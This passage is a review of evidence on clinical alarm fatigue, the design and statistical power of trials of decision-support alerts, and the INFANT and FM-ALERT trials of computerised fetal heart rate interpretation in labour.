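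The two Philadelphia studies therefore give conflicting evidence on alarm fatigue. The later one deserves more weight because it is larger and accounts for more alternative explanations, but it covers only one ward. It also can't rule out fatigue that builds up over months or years, because it looked at only the previous two hours. The finding that more experienced nurses respond more slowly could reflect such a long-term effect or a better ability to recognise harmless alarms.

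### Fatigue scores and measured behaviour

Much of the research on alarm fatigue uses questionnaires. In a survey of 92 intensive care staff in São Paulo, *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* found that 85% of the nurses and 69% of the nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced their attention or response. These answers show that staff think alarm fatigue is a problem, but they don't measure how much longer staff take to reach the patient.

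Measured responses can look quite different. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm first-level clinical alarms and 132 seconds to confirm second-level ones. An extra 128 alarms an hour slowed the median first-level response by one second. About five extra alarms an hour slowed the second-level response by the same amount, so 50 extra would add about ten seconds to it. But staff can confirm an alarm on a monitor without checking the patient, and those who are tired of the noise may press the button faster.

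*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 German nurses and found no significant difference in fatigue scores between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, but the survey was too small to rule out a modest difference.

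Staff can also miss alarms for reasons other than fatigue. Alarms can sound alike, and one can drown out another (Edworthy and Özcan, 2026, *What every intensivist should know about how to survive alarm fatigue*).

### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers also get many false alerts. Their software warns them when two aircraft are on course to come too close together, or when an aircraft is too low. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that at the American centres that handle aircraft between airports, 62% of the proximity warnings and 91% of the low-altitude warnings were a nuisance.

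Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a "cry wolf" effect in recorded flight tracks surrounding 495 conflict alerts. They counted 45% of the alerts as false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these were real alerts, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often already changed an aircraft's course before the alert.

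Controllers may be less vulnerable to alarm fatigue than nurses because they are already watching the traffic when an alert appears and can see at once whether it is real. A nurse in another room has to walk to the patient to find out. The test was also limited because the same researchers' *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009) covers only five facilities, too few to detect anything but a strong relationship between a centre's false alert rate and its response times. None of the centres had a false alert rate close to that of a hospital ward.

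False alerts can burden air traffic controllers without making them miss real ones. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examines a system in which 99.9% of the conflict alerts were false, partly because its position sensors were misaligned. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 73% said the false alerts increased their workload and 38% said the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic.

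### Alarm floods in process plants

Operators of refineries and chemical plants face a different problem, because one fault can set off hundreds of alarms at once. On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or about one every two and a half seconds. Even if every alarm had been correct and trusted, the operators couldn't have read and acted on them all in that time.

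A 1999 guide to alarm systems from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, recommends an average of no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. In the intensive care units Drew studied, each bed produced more than one alarm every ten minutes, and a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

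The guide limits how many alarms one operator receives, but hospitals usually set thresholds for each vital sign separately. A dozen thresholds that each seem reasonable can together trigger more alarms than one person can handle.

### What reduces alarms, and whether patients stay safe

Changing the settings is the simplest way to reduce alarms. Drew and colleagues recommend prompts that help staff fit alarm limits to each patient, alarms for an irregular heartbeat only when it starts or stops, and an option for hospitals to add a short delay before an alarm sounds. In the Kenyan unit, a 30-second delay would have removed 87% of the alarms, but staff would have heard about every lasting drop in oxygen half a minute later.

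Better software can help too, but the evidence is often weaker than the headline figure suggests. *Reducing False Alarm Rates and Workload in ICUs* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes improvements to how a Korean monitor recognises electrical noise. The share of its heart rhythm alarms that were false fell from 72% in a first trial with 17 patients to 28% in a second with 11. However, an established monitor attached to the same patients for comparison also had a smaller share of false alarms in the second trial (16%, down from 30%), so some of the improvement probably came from the change of patients between trials.

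The nurses' workload scores also fell by more than half between the two trials, which the researchers credit to the better software. But within each trial, nurses gave the two monitors similar scores, even in the first, where 72% of one monitor's alarms were false, compared with 30% of the other's. If that difference didn't affect the scores, the new software probably didn't cause the drop between trials.

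Oh and colleagues recorded only the alarms that went off, so they couldn't tell how many real problems the monitors missed. In the first trial, the established monitor gave about 322 correct alarms and the Korean one gave 63, on the same patients over the same days. In the second trial, the figures were 163 and 97. The Korean monitor may have missed real events, but the established one may also repeat its alarms more often or report more kinds of rhythm.

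Training can reduce alarms by teaching staff to fix their causes. *The effect of a clinical approach to ventilator alarm management* (Nasirmoghadas, Salimi Akinabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 75 nurses in two intensive care units. Nurses in one unit learned what causes common ventilator alarms and how to respond, and the researchers attached a guide to each machine. A month later, these nurses' average fatigue score had fallen from 24.9 to 20.2, and three common alarms had become 25% to 34% less frequent. Scores in the other unit didn't improve significantly.

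The alarm counts are more convincing than the fatigue scores, since nurses who have just finished a course on alarms may report less fatigue partly because the researchers expect it. But the researchers randomised only two units, each as a whole, so anything else that changed in one unit during that month could explain the difference. The trial also didn't measure whether nurses reached patients sooner or whether patients did better.

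Another approach is to tell staff more about each alarm without changing the number of alarms. On the ward filmed in 2012 and 2013 for the first Philadelphia study, alarm messages on nurses' phones showed only a room number and the word "monitor". In a simulation, *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a smartwatch that showed nurses the details of each alarm. The median response time for alarms that needed action fell from 8.1 minutes to 3.3. Nurses also responded faster to alarms that needed no action, apparently because checking each one took little effort.

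A hospital can test higher alarm thresholds by keeping the old ones running silently and reviewing the cases that only the old ones flag. This takes a lot of data because serious events are rare. The larger Philadelphia study recorded only 50 actionable alarms in 551 hours of video. Even if higher thresholds had caught all 50, the true share they would miss could still be as high as 6%.

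## How trials of decision support measure success

In trials, decision support raises the share of patients who get recommended care by a few percentage points on average, but patients' health hardly changes. This is partly because serious harm is rare and an alert can prevent only a small part of it, so a trial might need more than a million people to detect the benefit.

### What researchers count as success

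Researchers who test a sepsis alert can measure its accuracy on old records, a process outcome such as the time to antibiotics, or a patient outcome such as the number of deaths. They should also count unnecessary antibiotics, other harms, and the time nurses spend on false alerts. Otherwise a hospital that gave antibiotics to everyone with a fever could look successful, because its average time to antibiotics would fall.

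Accuracy is the easiest of these to improve. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials, 40 of which had positive results. AI that recognises patterns in images or signals improved diagnostic accuracy fairly consistently, while AI that predicts risks or recommends decisions had mixed results. The count of 40 is hard to interpret because the review judged each trial mainly by its own primary outcome, so finding more polyps counts the same as preventing deaths.

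Most trials of alerts measure what staff do. Chen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System*, reviewed 106 randomised trials and found that 57% had only such process measures as their main outcome. Measuring only process is reasonable for vaccination, which has a well-established benefit, but less so for prescribing errors. *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care* cites an estimate that only about 1% of medication errors injure the patient, so an alert that prevented 1,000 errors would prevent about ten injuries.

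Few trials measure harms. Only 15% of the alert trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed measured alarm fatigue, and only four of the 106 trials described errors made by the software. SCREEN, a trial of sepsis alerts on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals, is an exception. In *Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial*, Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues planned to compare how many days patients spent without antibiotics and how many patients picked up drug-resistant bacteria.

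### What the pooled trials found

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients. Decision support increased the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6), from 39% in the typical control group to about 45%. Even when the researchers used only the best result from each trial, the gain was 8.5 points.

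Thirty trials reported yes-or-no clinical results, such as whether patients reached a blood pressure target, had a blood clot in the lung or died. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better.

The recommended care may still have been effective despite such a small clinical effect. If a treatment cuts a patient's risk by a fifth, giving it to another 5.8% of patients cuts total harm by only about 1%. The trials are consistent with a benefit of that size and with no benefit.

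The gains also varied widely around the average. They were 10 points or more in a quarter of the trials, and 62 points in one. Kwan and colleagues looked for features of the software or the setting that could explain these differences, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

These trials are only a rough guide to how well decision support works on ambiguous signals. Kwan and colleagues excluded specialised diagnostic software, such as programs that read medical images, and 72% of the trials took place in outpatient clinics. Most of the software reminded doctors to follow a guideline. An alert about a fetal heart trace is more likely to be wrong than a reminder that a vaccination is due, but it could also tell the midwife something she couldn't easily have looked up.

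*Digital patient safety interventions in primary care*, a newer synthesis, includes trials up to June 2025. It reports odds ratios, which divide the odds of a result in one group by the odds in the other. Here, a ratio above 1 means an improvement. For medication safety, decision support alone had an odds ratio of 1.21 on process measures. Starting from Kwan's 39%, that would be a gain of between four and five percentage points, close to the older estimate.

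The newer result for patients is more encouraging. Across 12 trials that reported adverse events, mostly hospital admissions, the odds ratio was 1.17 in favour of the intervention (confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If 10% of patients would otherwise have an adverse event, the intervention would reduce that share to about 8.7%. However, eight of the 12 trials tested combinations of measures, such as decision support and feedback to doctors on their past prescribing. Smaller trials also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished.

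### How the benefit shrinks

A simple formula shows why even a good alert may have little effect on patients:

largest possible reduction in harm = share preventable × share newly detected × share acted on × effectiveness of the action

Suppose that earlier care could in principle prevent 38% of serious harm. In half of those cases staff learn something new from the alert, they act on half of these alerts, and the action works half the time. Serious harm then falls by 0.38 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 5%. This is an upper limit because the calculation leaves out any harm from false alarms and omission errors. Even if the software improved until staff learned something new from it in every preventable case, the reduction would be only 9.5%.

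Clinicians may well act on decision support less than half the time. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that clinicians used it 34% of the time on average. Only 12% of otherwise eligible studies reported this figure, so the true rate is uncertain.

Small reductions are very hard to detect. For a trial that randomises individuals, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

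n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who have the event without alerts, and p₂ is the share who have it with alerts. The 7.85 follows from the conventional choices of 80% power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and a 5% significance level (the chance of reporting an effect when there is none). The table shows the number of people needed per group for a rare event and for one ten times as common.

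| Reduction in the event | If 0.7% have the event | If 7% have the event |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50,000 | 4,700 |
| 10% | 210,000 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 870,000 | 81,000 |

The number of people a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so an effect a quarter as large needs about 16 times as many. By contrast, a trial could detect Kwan's average improvement in care, from 39% to 45%, with about 1,100 patients per group. A trial can therefore easily be large enough to show that staff changed what they did but hundreds of times too small to show whether this helped anyone.

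A trial that is too small can also make a useful alert look useless. If the true reduction is 5% and the trial has 50,000 people per group, the risk ratio will typically be about 0.95, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.82 to 1.10. That interval includes both an 18% reduction and a 10% increase, but people may summarise the result as "no effect".

A trial's planning assumptions therefore matter a great deal. In the old records that Arabi and colleagues used to plan SCREEN, 18.3% of ward patients would have triggered an alert, and these patients accounted for nearly half of all deaths. The researchers assumed that 90% of those deaths were in patients with sepsis and that the alerts would halve deaths in this group. Mortality across all patients would then fall from 3.13% to 2.46%, a relative reduction of 21%. The trial needed 65,250 patients to detect a reduction of that size.

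An alert is unlikely to halve deaths from sepsis, because some patients will already be getting treatment and staff won't act on every alert. If the alert told staff something new in half of sepsis cases and they acted on half of those, a treatment that halved deaths among the patients who received it would reduce sepsis deaths overall by about 12.5%.

### Whom to randomise

The simplest design randomises patients, so a nurse sees alerts for some patients but not others. But the nurse may learn from the alerts which warning signs matter and treat the control patients better too. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* advises against randomising patients for this reason. If alerts cut harm by 20% and the control patients get half of that benefit, the measured reduction is only 11%, and the trial needs almost four times as many patients.

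Researchers can avoid much of this by randomising doctors, wards or whole hospitals. Randomising whole hospitals separates the groups best, because doctors in the same hospital talk to each other. These trials need more patients, because patients on the same ward share staff and have similar illnesses, so each extra patient adds less information. Under SCREEN's own assumptions, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 19,000 people in total, less than a third of the number its ward design required. Kwan and colleagues found that 18 of 113 trials that randomised groups had ignored this similarity in their analysis, which usually makes confidence intervals too narrow.

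Patients also move between wards. SCREEN counts each patient as belonging to their first ward, so someone who moves from a ward without alerts to one with them still counts as a control. This makes the alerts look less effective than they are. Leaving out everyone who moved could be worse, because an alert may have caused the move.

Whole clinics can drop out as well. In several trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed, clinics left after learning that they would be controls. The researchers saw no clear risk of bias in this, but the clinics that stay may be unusually motivated, and their patients might do well whatever software the clinics use.

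SCREEN is a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward begins without alerts and groups of wards switch them on in random order until all have them. Each ward serves partly as its own control, and every ward eventually gets the software, which makes it easier to recruit hospitals. But as *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* explains, the control data come, on average, from earlier dates than the intervention data. If care was already improving, the analysis will attribute that improvement to the alerts unless it adjusts for calendar time. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016), report that 67% of published stepped-wedge trials did not make this adjustment.

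SCREEN started in October 2019, a few months before the COVID-19 pandemic. Hospitals turned some wards over to COVID patients, who were more likely to die. Wards were probably converted more often after their alerts had been switched on, so without an adjustment the alerts could have appeared to increase deaths. Arabi and colleagues added the COVID status of each ward to their model and extended two of the trial periods because admissions had fallen by more than half.

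Comparing a hospital before and after it installs software is even weaker evidence, because there is no control group to reveal such trends. The 2026 review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* found lower mortality with these scores (odds ratio 0.79), but eight of the 11 studies it pooled were uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons, and only one was a randomised trial.

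Even a well-randomised trial may test more than the alert. In SCREEN, the wards that got the alert also got training, feedback and a dashboard that showed managers how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, so the trial measures the effect of the whole package. All five hospitals ran a sepsis awareness campaign at the start, which may have improved care on the control wards too. In Chen's review, 47 of the 106 trials combined the software with at least one other intervention, such as staff education.

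### Silent flags and blinding

Silent flags let researchers compare patients who crossed the same threshold. Without them, researchers would have to compare patients the alert identified with patients doctors identified, and the second group may be sicker.

This comparison is also much less diluted, because it leaves out the patients for whom no alert would have gone off. Under SCREEN's assumptions, deaths among flagged patients would fall from 8.2% to 4.5%. If we ignore the similarity of patients within wards, a trial could detect this fall with about 1,400 flagged patients, which would require about 7,500 admissions. A trial that compared all patients would need 19,000 admissions.

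A trial that compares only flagged patients can't detect omission errors. If nurses with alerts pay less attention to everyone else, the harm falls on patients who never trigger a flag. Visible alerts may also change who gets flagged, because nurses trained on sepsis may measure blood pressure more often and find more abnormal values. SCREEN's main analysis therefore includes all patients and compares flagged patients separately.

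Staff know when they are receiving alerts, so researchers can't blind them as they would in a drug trial. According to *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes*, a review of 39 trials of AI tools found that only about 10% were double-blind. The lack of blinding matters little when the outcome is death but a lot when it is a diagnosis, since staff who have just seen an alert are more likely to look for the disease and record it. Researchers can reduce this bias by asking experts to review each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

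Records can improve without any change in care. Kwan and colleagues thought electronic records were unlikely to favour one group, but in their analysis documentation improved more than any other behaviour, by 7.1 points, compared with 4.4 for prescribing. Some of that gain may come from doctors who already gave the recommended care and began recording it.

### Composite outcomes, competing events and subgroups

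Because deaths are rare, researchers often use a composite outcome, which counts several bad events together, such as death, cardiac arrest and transfer to intensive care. If this raises the event rate from 0.7% to 7%, the trial needs about a tenth as many people. But the most common event dominates the total, and it is often the least serious.

A composite outcome may include something the alert is meant to cause, such as transfer to intensive care. For example, alerts might cut deaths from 0.7% to 0.5% and prompt staff to move more patients to intensive care, so that transfers among survivors rise from 5% to 6%. The composite of death or transfer would then rise from 5.7% to 6.5%, and the alerts would appear harmful even though they saved lives. Researchers should report each part of a composite separately and exclude anything that staff do in response to the alert.

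Competing events cause a similar problem. A patient who dies on the second day can't go to intensive care on the third, so software that fails to prevent early deaths may seem to reduce transfers. A patient who dies early also has a short hospital stay, so an alert that saves lives can make the average stay longer. SCREEN's main outcome is death in hospital within 90 days, which excludes patients who die at home after discharge. Following patients after discharge as well can show whether the alerts prevented deaths or only changed where they happened.

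If the overall result is disappointing, researchers often look for a subgroup that benefited. Even if the software does nothing, testing ten independent subgroups gives about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. It is safer to choose a few subgroups in advance and test whether the effect differs between them, since an effect can be significant in one subgroup and not in another only because the first has more patients.

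Even findings pooled from many trials can disappear when more trials are added. In 2010, the same research group reported larger improvements at institutions with long experience of health software, but Kwan and colleagues found no such association when they repeated the analysis with more trials. The new analysis found gains 14.7 points larger in trials with children, but trials were not randomly assigned to children or adults, so this may reflect other differences between the trials.

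### Finding the broken link

When a trial finds no benefit, researchers need to know which step failed, because a different threshold won't help if staff already knew about every patient the software flagged. They can find out only if they planned to record the following:

- **Flags and events in both groups.** Researchers need the time of every flag, silent or not, and whether the patient really had the event. They also need to check patients without flags, or they can't count misses.
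- **What staff had already done.** For each flagged patient, Arabi and colleagues planned to check the 12 hours before the flag for blood tests, cultures and antibiotics. They then count a new test or drug only if the patient hadn't already had it.
- **Whether a person received the alert, and when.** SCREEN's dashboard tracked how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, against targets of 15 minutes for nurses and 30 for doctors. Pressing a button doesn't prove that someone thought about the patient, so researchers also need to observe or interview staff.
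- **What staff did next.** SCREEN records new antibiotics within three and within 12 hours, which can show whether action came but came too late.
- **What else was going on.** Other alerts, changes in hospital policy and software failures can all explain a null result. Only six of the 106 trials in Chen's review mentioned whether the hospital already used other decision support.

In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) describe a trial in which decision support changed treatment but did not improve outcomes. They randomised 79 anaesthetists in Utrecht, who treated over 12,000 patients, either to see each patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery or to work as usual. Those who saw the risk gave significantly more preventive drugs, but their patients were no less likely to feel sick. The drugs had worked in earlier trials,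 so they may have gone to the wrong patients, or the increase may have been too small.

The researchers then reintroduced the software with a recommended treatment next to each risk. This time, doctors' decisions improved and fewer patients felt sick. The recommendation may not explain all of the improvement, because the second study compared periods before and after the change, and 34 of its 42 doctors had taken part in the first trial and knew the results. But the changes in drug use and sickness both varied with patients' predicted risk, which the researchers could calculate for both periods. A general shift in the hospital's habits would be less likely to produce that pattern.

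## Fetal heart rate alerts in labour

In three randomised trials with more than 54,000 women in total, fetal heart rate alerts did not detectably improve babies' health. In the largest trial, INFANT, the software also recorded alerts for the control group without showing them to staff, and experts reviewed the care of the worst-affected babies. These data show fairly well why the alerts did not help. Most red alerts came in labours that ended well, and the software misread many of the traces that mattered most. Staff also seem to have recognised many of the dangerous traces without help and then made poor decisions about them.

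### How the software turns a trace into an alert

The INFANT trial shares its name with the software it tested. K2 Medical Systems, a spin-off from the University of Plymouth, designed the software to run on Guardian, its bedside computer system, which displays the trace next to the mother's vital signs and the progress of her labour. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2018), in *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour*, the trial's full report, describe how the software gets from a trace to an alert:

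1. It checks whether the signal is good enough to analyse.
2. It measures the baby's baseline heart rate and how much the rate varies around it. It also finds contractions, accelerations (brief rises in heart rate) and decelerations (dips), and records the type and timing of each dip.
3. It applies programmed rules to these features to assess the overall pattern.
4. If the pattern is abnormal, it shows a blue alert for a mild abnormality, a yellow one for a moderate abnormality or a red one for a severe abnormality.

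The software interprets the trace but doesn't recommend any action, so a midwife who sees a red alert has to decide whether to call an obstetrician, test the baby's blood or wait. It also takes no account of anything beyond the trace, such as how long the labour has lasted, how fast it is progressing and whether the baby has passed meconium (its first stool), all of which can change how a midwife interprets the same pattern.

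The developers had tested the software on old records in three studies, and it read traces as well as expert obstetricians. In labours that had ended in stillbirth, it detected the problem more than six hours before staff acted and more than two hours before the experts who reread the traces. Those results made a trial on working wards worthwhile.

### The theory that staff miss abnormal traces

Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, tested the theory that much poor care in labour comes from failing to recognise abnormal traces. If so, alerts should reduce harm to babies. The researchers also expected that recognising normal traces more reliably would spare some women an unnecessary caesarean or instrumental delivery.

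The INFANT researchers had good reasons to believe that software could help. A 1990 study compared 38 babies who were severely short of oxygen at birth with 120 other babies. The heart rate trace was abnormal for 87% of the oxygen-deprived babies and 29% of the others, and staff took an average of 128 minutes to recognise a severe abnormality. In another study, 74% of babies in poor condition at birth had received substandard care. This fell to 9% after the hospital began reviewing these cases regularly and then made training in reading traces compulsory. The INFANT researchers doubted that most hospitals could sustain such intensive training, whereas software would work equally well at any hour.

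Some of the evidence, though, could equally reflect poor responses to problems that staff had noticed. A review of 64 births with poor outcomes found 14 in which staff either hadn't noticed a significant abnormality or had noticed it and done nothing. In an Oxford study, clinicians failed to respond to clear signs of trouble in 26% of cerebral palsy cases and half of the deaths. Neither figure separates staff who didn't see the problem from those who saw it and responded badly. An alert can help the first group much more than the second.

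### What INFANT did and found

Between January 2010 and August 2013, the researchers recruited 47,062 women at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland. All were at least 35 weeks pregnant with one baby or twins, and staff had already decided to monitor the baby's heart continuously. Guardian randomly assigned each woman to either alerts or silent flags only. The same staff looked after both groups and knew which group each woman was in. They learned to use the software but got no extra training in how to respond to an abnormal trace.

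The main outcome was whether the baby died, had a brain injury, or spent at least two days in a neonatal unit with signs of trouble at birth.

| Outcome | Alerts (23,263 babies) | No alerts (23,351 babies) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any poor outcome | 172 | 171 | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Stillbirth during labour | 1 | 2 | 0.50 (0.05 to 5.53) |
| Death within 28 days | 6 | 4 | 1.51 (0.42 to 5.33) |
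| Brain injury that needed cooling treatment | 18 | 21 | 0.86 (0.46 to 1.61) |
| Neonatal unit stay with signs of trouble at birth | 147 | 144 | 1.02 (0.81 to 1.29) |

INFANT found almost no difference between the groups. The confidence interval makes a reduction in harm of more than 18% unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. By the dilution formula, a reasonably good alert might reduce harm by only about 5%, and INFANT had almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

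About 85% of the poor outcomes were neonatal unit stays, the mildest kind counted. There were only 25 deaths and brain injuries with alerts and 27 without, so the trial provides little evidence on whether alerts affect the most serious harm. The researchers expected three poor outcomes per 1,000 births and designed the trial to detect a halving of that rate. The actual rate was seven per 1,000, mostly because neonatal stays were more common than they had assumed, which gave the trial more power than planned.

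The number would have been even higher if the researchers hadn't tightened the definition during the trial. The original definition counted any long stay with breathing or feeding problems, and about 18 in every 1,000 babies met it, many for reasons unrelated to a lack of oxygen. A panel of neonatologists who didn't know which group each baby was in then decided which cases to keep. When the researchers applied a much stricter cut-off as a check, the groups were still nearly equal, at 28 and 29.

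The secondary outcomes were also mostly similar with and without alerts. Dangerously acidic blood at birth was slightly more common with alerts (148 babies against 131). Very low Apgar scores, which quickly rate a newborn's condition, were less common (43 against 65). This is the most hopeful result in the trial, but it could be due to chance (risk ratio 0.67, 99% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.11). The researchers used 99% intervals for secondary outcomes because they tested so many. A 95% interval would only just have excluded 1. The Apgar difference is probably noise, since acidosis, a more objective measure, went the other way.

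The researchers also followed a sample of the surviving children to the age of two, using a questionnaire in which parents describe how their child plays and talks. The average score was 98.0 with alerts and 97.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Major disability was about equally common (5.7% with alerts and 6.0% without). This part of the trial is weaker because only 56% of the families contacted replied, and those who did were more often white and less often smokers than those who didn't.

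An early count of deaths up to the age of two worried the researchers. It found 20 in one group and 40 in the other, which was hard to explain because the babies had done equally well at birth. The count was incomplete because the national authority in England had searched for deaths in less than half of the children. The complete count was 29 deaths in the group with alerts and 35 in the group without.

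### What staff did differently

The alerts changed some of what staff did. Staff sampled the baby's blood during labour to test its acidity in 10.3% of women when they could see the alerts and 9.5% when they couldn't (risk ratio 1.08, 99% interval 1.01 to 1.16). Among women who had at least one yellow alert, there were 0.35 yellow alerts an hour when staff could see them and 0.40 when they couldn't. The same share of women in both groups had at least one yellow alert, so the difference came from repeated alerts.

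Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that staff who saw a yellow alert may have improved the trace, for example by reducing the dose of a drug that strengthens contractions or helping the mother change position. If so, the alerts worked as intended on moderate abnormalities, but nearly all of these babies would have been fine anyway.

Caesarean rates were similar with alerts (24.4%) and without (23.8%), as were instrumental delivery rates (24.5% and 24.7%). The software therefore also fell short of the hope that it would reassure staff and prevent unnecessary operations.

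One worry was that midwives would leave women alone more often if a computer was monitoring the trace, which would be a form of automation bias. Midwives sign entries in Guardian with a thumbprint, so the researchers counted thumbprints as a rough measure of whether someone was in the room. The rate was 4.22 an hour with alerts and 4.21 without. Thumbprints can't show whether midwives in the room paid less attention to the trace. One mother in an interview study during the trial's pilot phase thought that staff had used the software to justify delaying a delivery.

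### Where the benefit was lost

Of the women in the alert group, 97.5% had at least one alert, 74.5% had a yellow one and 10.8% had a red one. A typical woman had nine alerts. Because almost every labour triggered an alert, the presence of at least one gave a midwife almost no information about whether a particular baby was in danger.

Red alerts were more selective, but harm is so rare that most of them were bound to be false alarms. About 0.74% of babies in the alert group had a poor outcome. Even if all of them had set off a red alert, only about 7% (0.74 / 10.8) of labours with a red alert would have ended in harm. If red alerts caught half of those babies, the figure would be about 3.5%. As in the Oxford figures, this calculation counts babies saved by a quick delivery as false alarms.

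Some red alerts were wrong about the trace. Philip Steer, one of the investigators, examined 473 traces with a red alert and judged the last red alert to be a valid concern about the baby in 276 of them (58%). In 128 cases (27%), the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's. In 36 others, the software had misclassified an acceleration, which is usually a good sign. "Valid" means that the trace was worrying, but most babies with worrying traces are born healthy, so 58% and 7% are compatible.

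The software also misread traces when babies were in trouble. In *Computerised analysis of intrapartum fetal heart rate patterns and adverse outcomes*, Steer, Kovar and colleagues (2018) examined the 71 babies in the trial who died or had both a poor outcome and dangerously acidic blood. A panel rated the computer's reading of each trace from 0 (completely invalid) to 10 (completely valid). Only 24 readings (34%) scored 10, and 28 (39%) scored 6 or less. The main problem in those 28 cases was that the software had missed decelerations in 15, reduced variability in seven, and overly frequent contractions in five. These are basic features of a trace, but the software had matched experts in its developers' tests.

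A reading below 10 isn't necessarily a miss, because the software could get a detail wrong and still show a red alert. The panel also reviewed only babies who had poor outcomes, and a trace can look more alarming to someone who knows how the labour ended. Even with a generous allowance for both, the software clearly failed on some of the babies it was meant to help.

Showing staff the red alerts made no measurable difference to how quickly babies were born. The median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes whether or not staff could see the alert (hazard ratio 0.99, 99% interval 0.92 to 1.06). If the alerts had told staff about problems they hadn't noticed, babies should have been born sooner when the alerts were visible. Staff may already have known about the problem, or they may have seen the alert and decided that it didn't call for a quick delivery, which would often have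 been correct when the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat.

The review of the 71 worst cases helps to choose between these explanations. A panel of a senior obstetrician, a neonatologist and a midwife graded the care without knowing which group each woman was in.

| Panel's judgement of care | Alerts (35 babies) | No alerts (36 babies) |
|---|---|---|
| Not substandard | 11 | 15 |
| Substandard, but better care would have made no difference | 7 | 2 |
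| Substandard, and better care might have made a difference | 3 | 6 |
| Substandard, and better care would probably have made a difference | 14 | 13 |

In this review, care was substandard in some way in 45 of the 71 cases (63%). In 27 cases (38%), it was bad enough that better care could reasonably have been expected to change the outcome. People quote both figures, but the 38% is more useful for judging alerts because it is closer to the share of serious harm that anyone could have prevented.

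Substandard care was no rarer with alerts (24 of 35 babies) than without them (21 of 36). According to Brocklehurst and colleagues, most of the preventable cases seemed to involve poor decisions after staff had recognised that the trace was abnormal. The theory behind the trial was therefore mostly wrong, at least for these hospitals, where problems with management mattered more, relative to failures of recognition, than the researchers had thought.

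This fits awkwardly with the finding that the software misread so many of the same traces. The theory arguably never got a fair test, because the software missed decelerations and so the trial couldn't measure what perfect recognition would achieve. But the possible benefit of perfect recognition also looks small. If alerts had prevented all 13 of the control group's probably avoidable cases, the number of poor outcomes there would have fallen from 171 to 158, or about 8%, a difference INFANT was too small to detect. The possible benefit may be somewhat larger, because the panel didn't review the other 135 babies in the control group with poor outcomes, most of whom were less severely affected.

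### FM-ALERT and the pooled trials

A second British trial, FM-ALERT, tested different software, developed at the University of Porto. Nunes, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues randomised 7,730 women at five hospitals between 2011 and 2014 (*Central fetal monitoring with and without computer analysis*). Staff in one group got computer analysis and real-time alerts, and staff in the other read the traces by eye. The main outcome was metabolic acidosis, a dangerous acidity of the baby's blood at birth that points to a lack of oxygen. It occurred in 16 babies with alerts (0.40%) and 22 without (0.58%), a risk ratio of 0.69 (confidence interval 0.36 to 1.31).

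A 31% reduction would be a very good result, but the trial was too small to establish whether it was real. The researchers had expected acidosis in 2.8% of the control group and chose a sample large enough to detect a fall to 1.8%. The actual control rate was 0.58%, about a fifth of what they expected. At that rate, detecting the same relative reduction would take about 17,000 women per group, and the trial had fewer than 4,000. Even if the software had reduced acidosis by as much as they hoped, the trial would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a significant difference.

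INFANT is a much larger trial, and its acidosis figures point in the opposite direction. *Intrapartum cardiotocography with and without computer analysis* (Campanile, D’Alessandro and colleagues, 2018) pooled the two trials with a small one from a single Bulgarian hospital, for a total of 54,492 women. The pooled risk ratio for acidosis was 0.72 (interval 0.37 to 1.40). However, the raw totals were 169 cases with computer analysis and 169 without, in groups of almost identical size, so the ratio is not good evidence of a benefit that more data would confirm.

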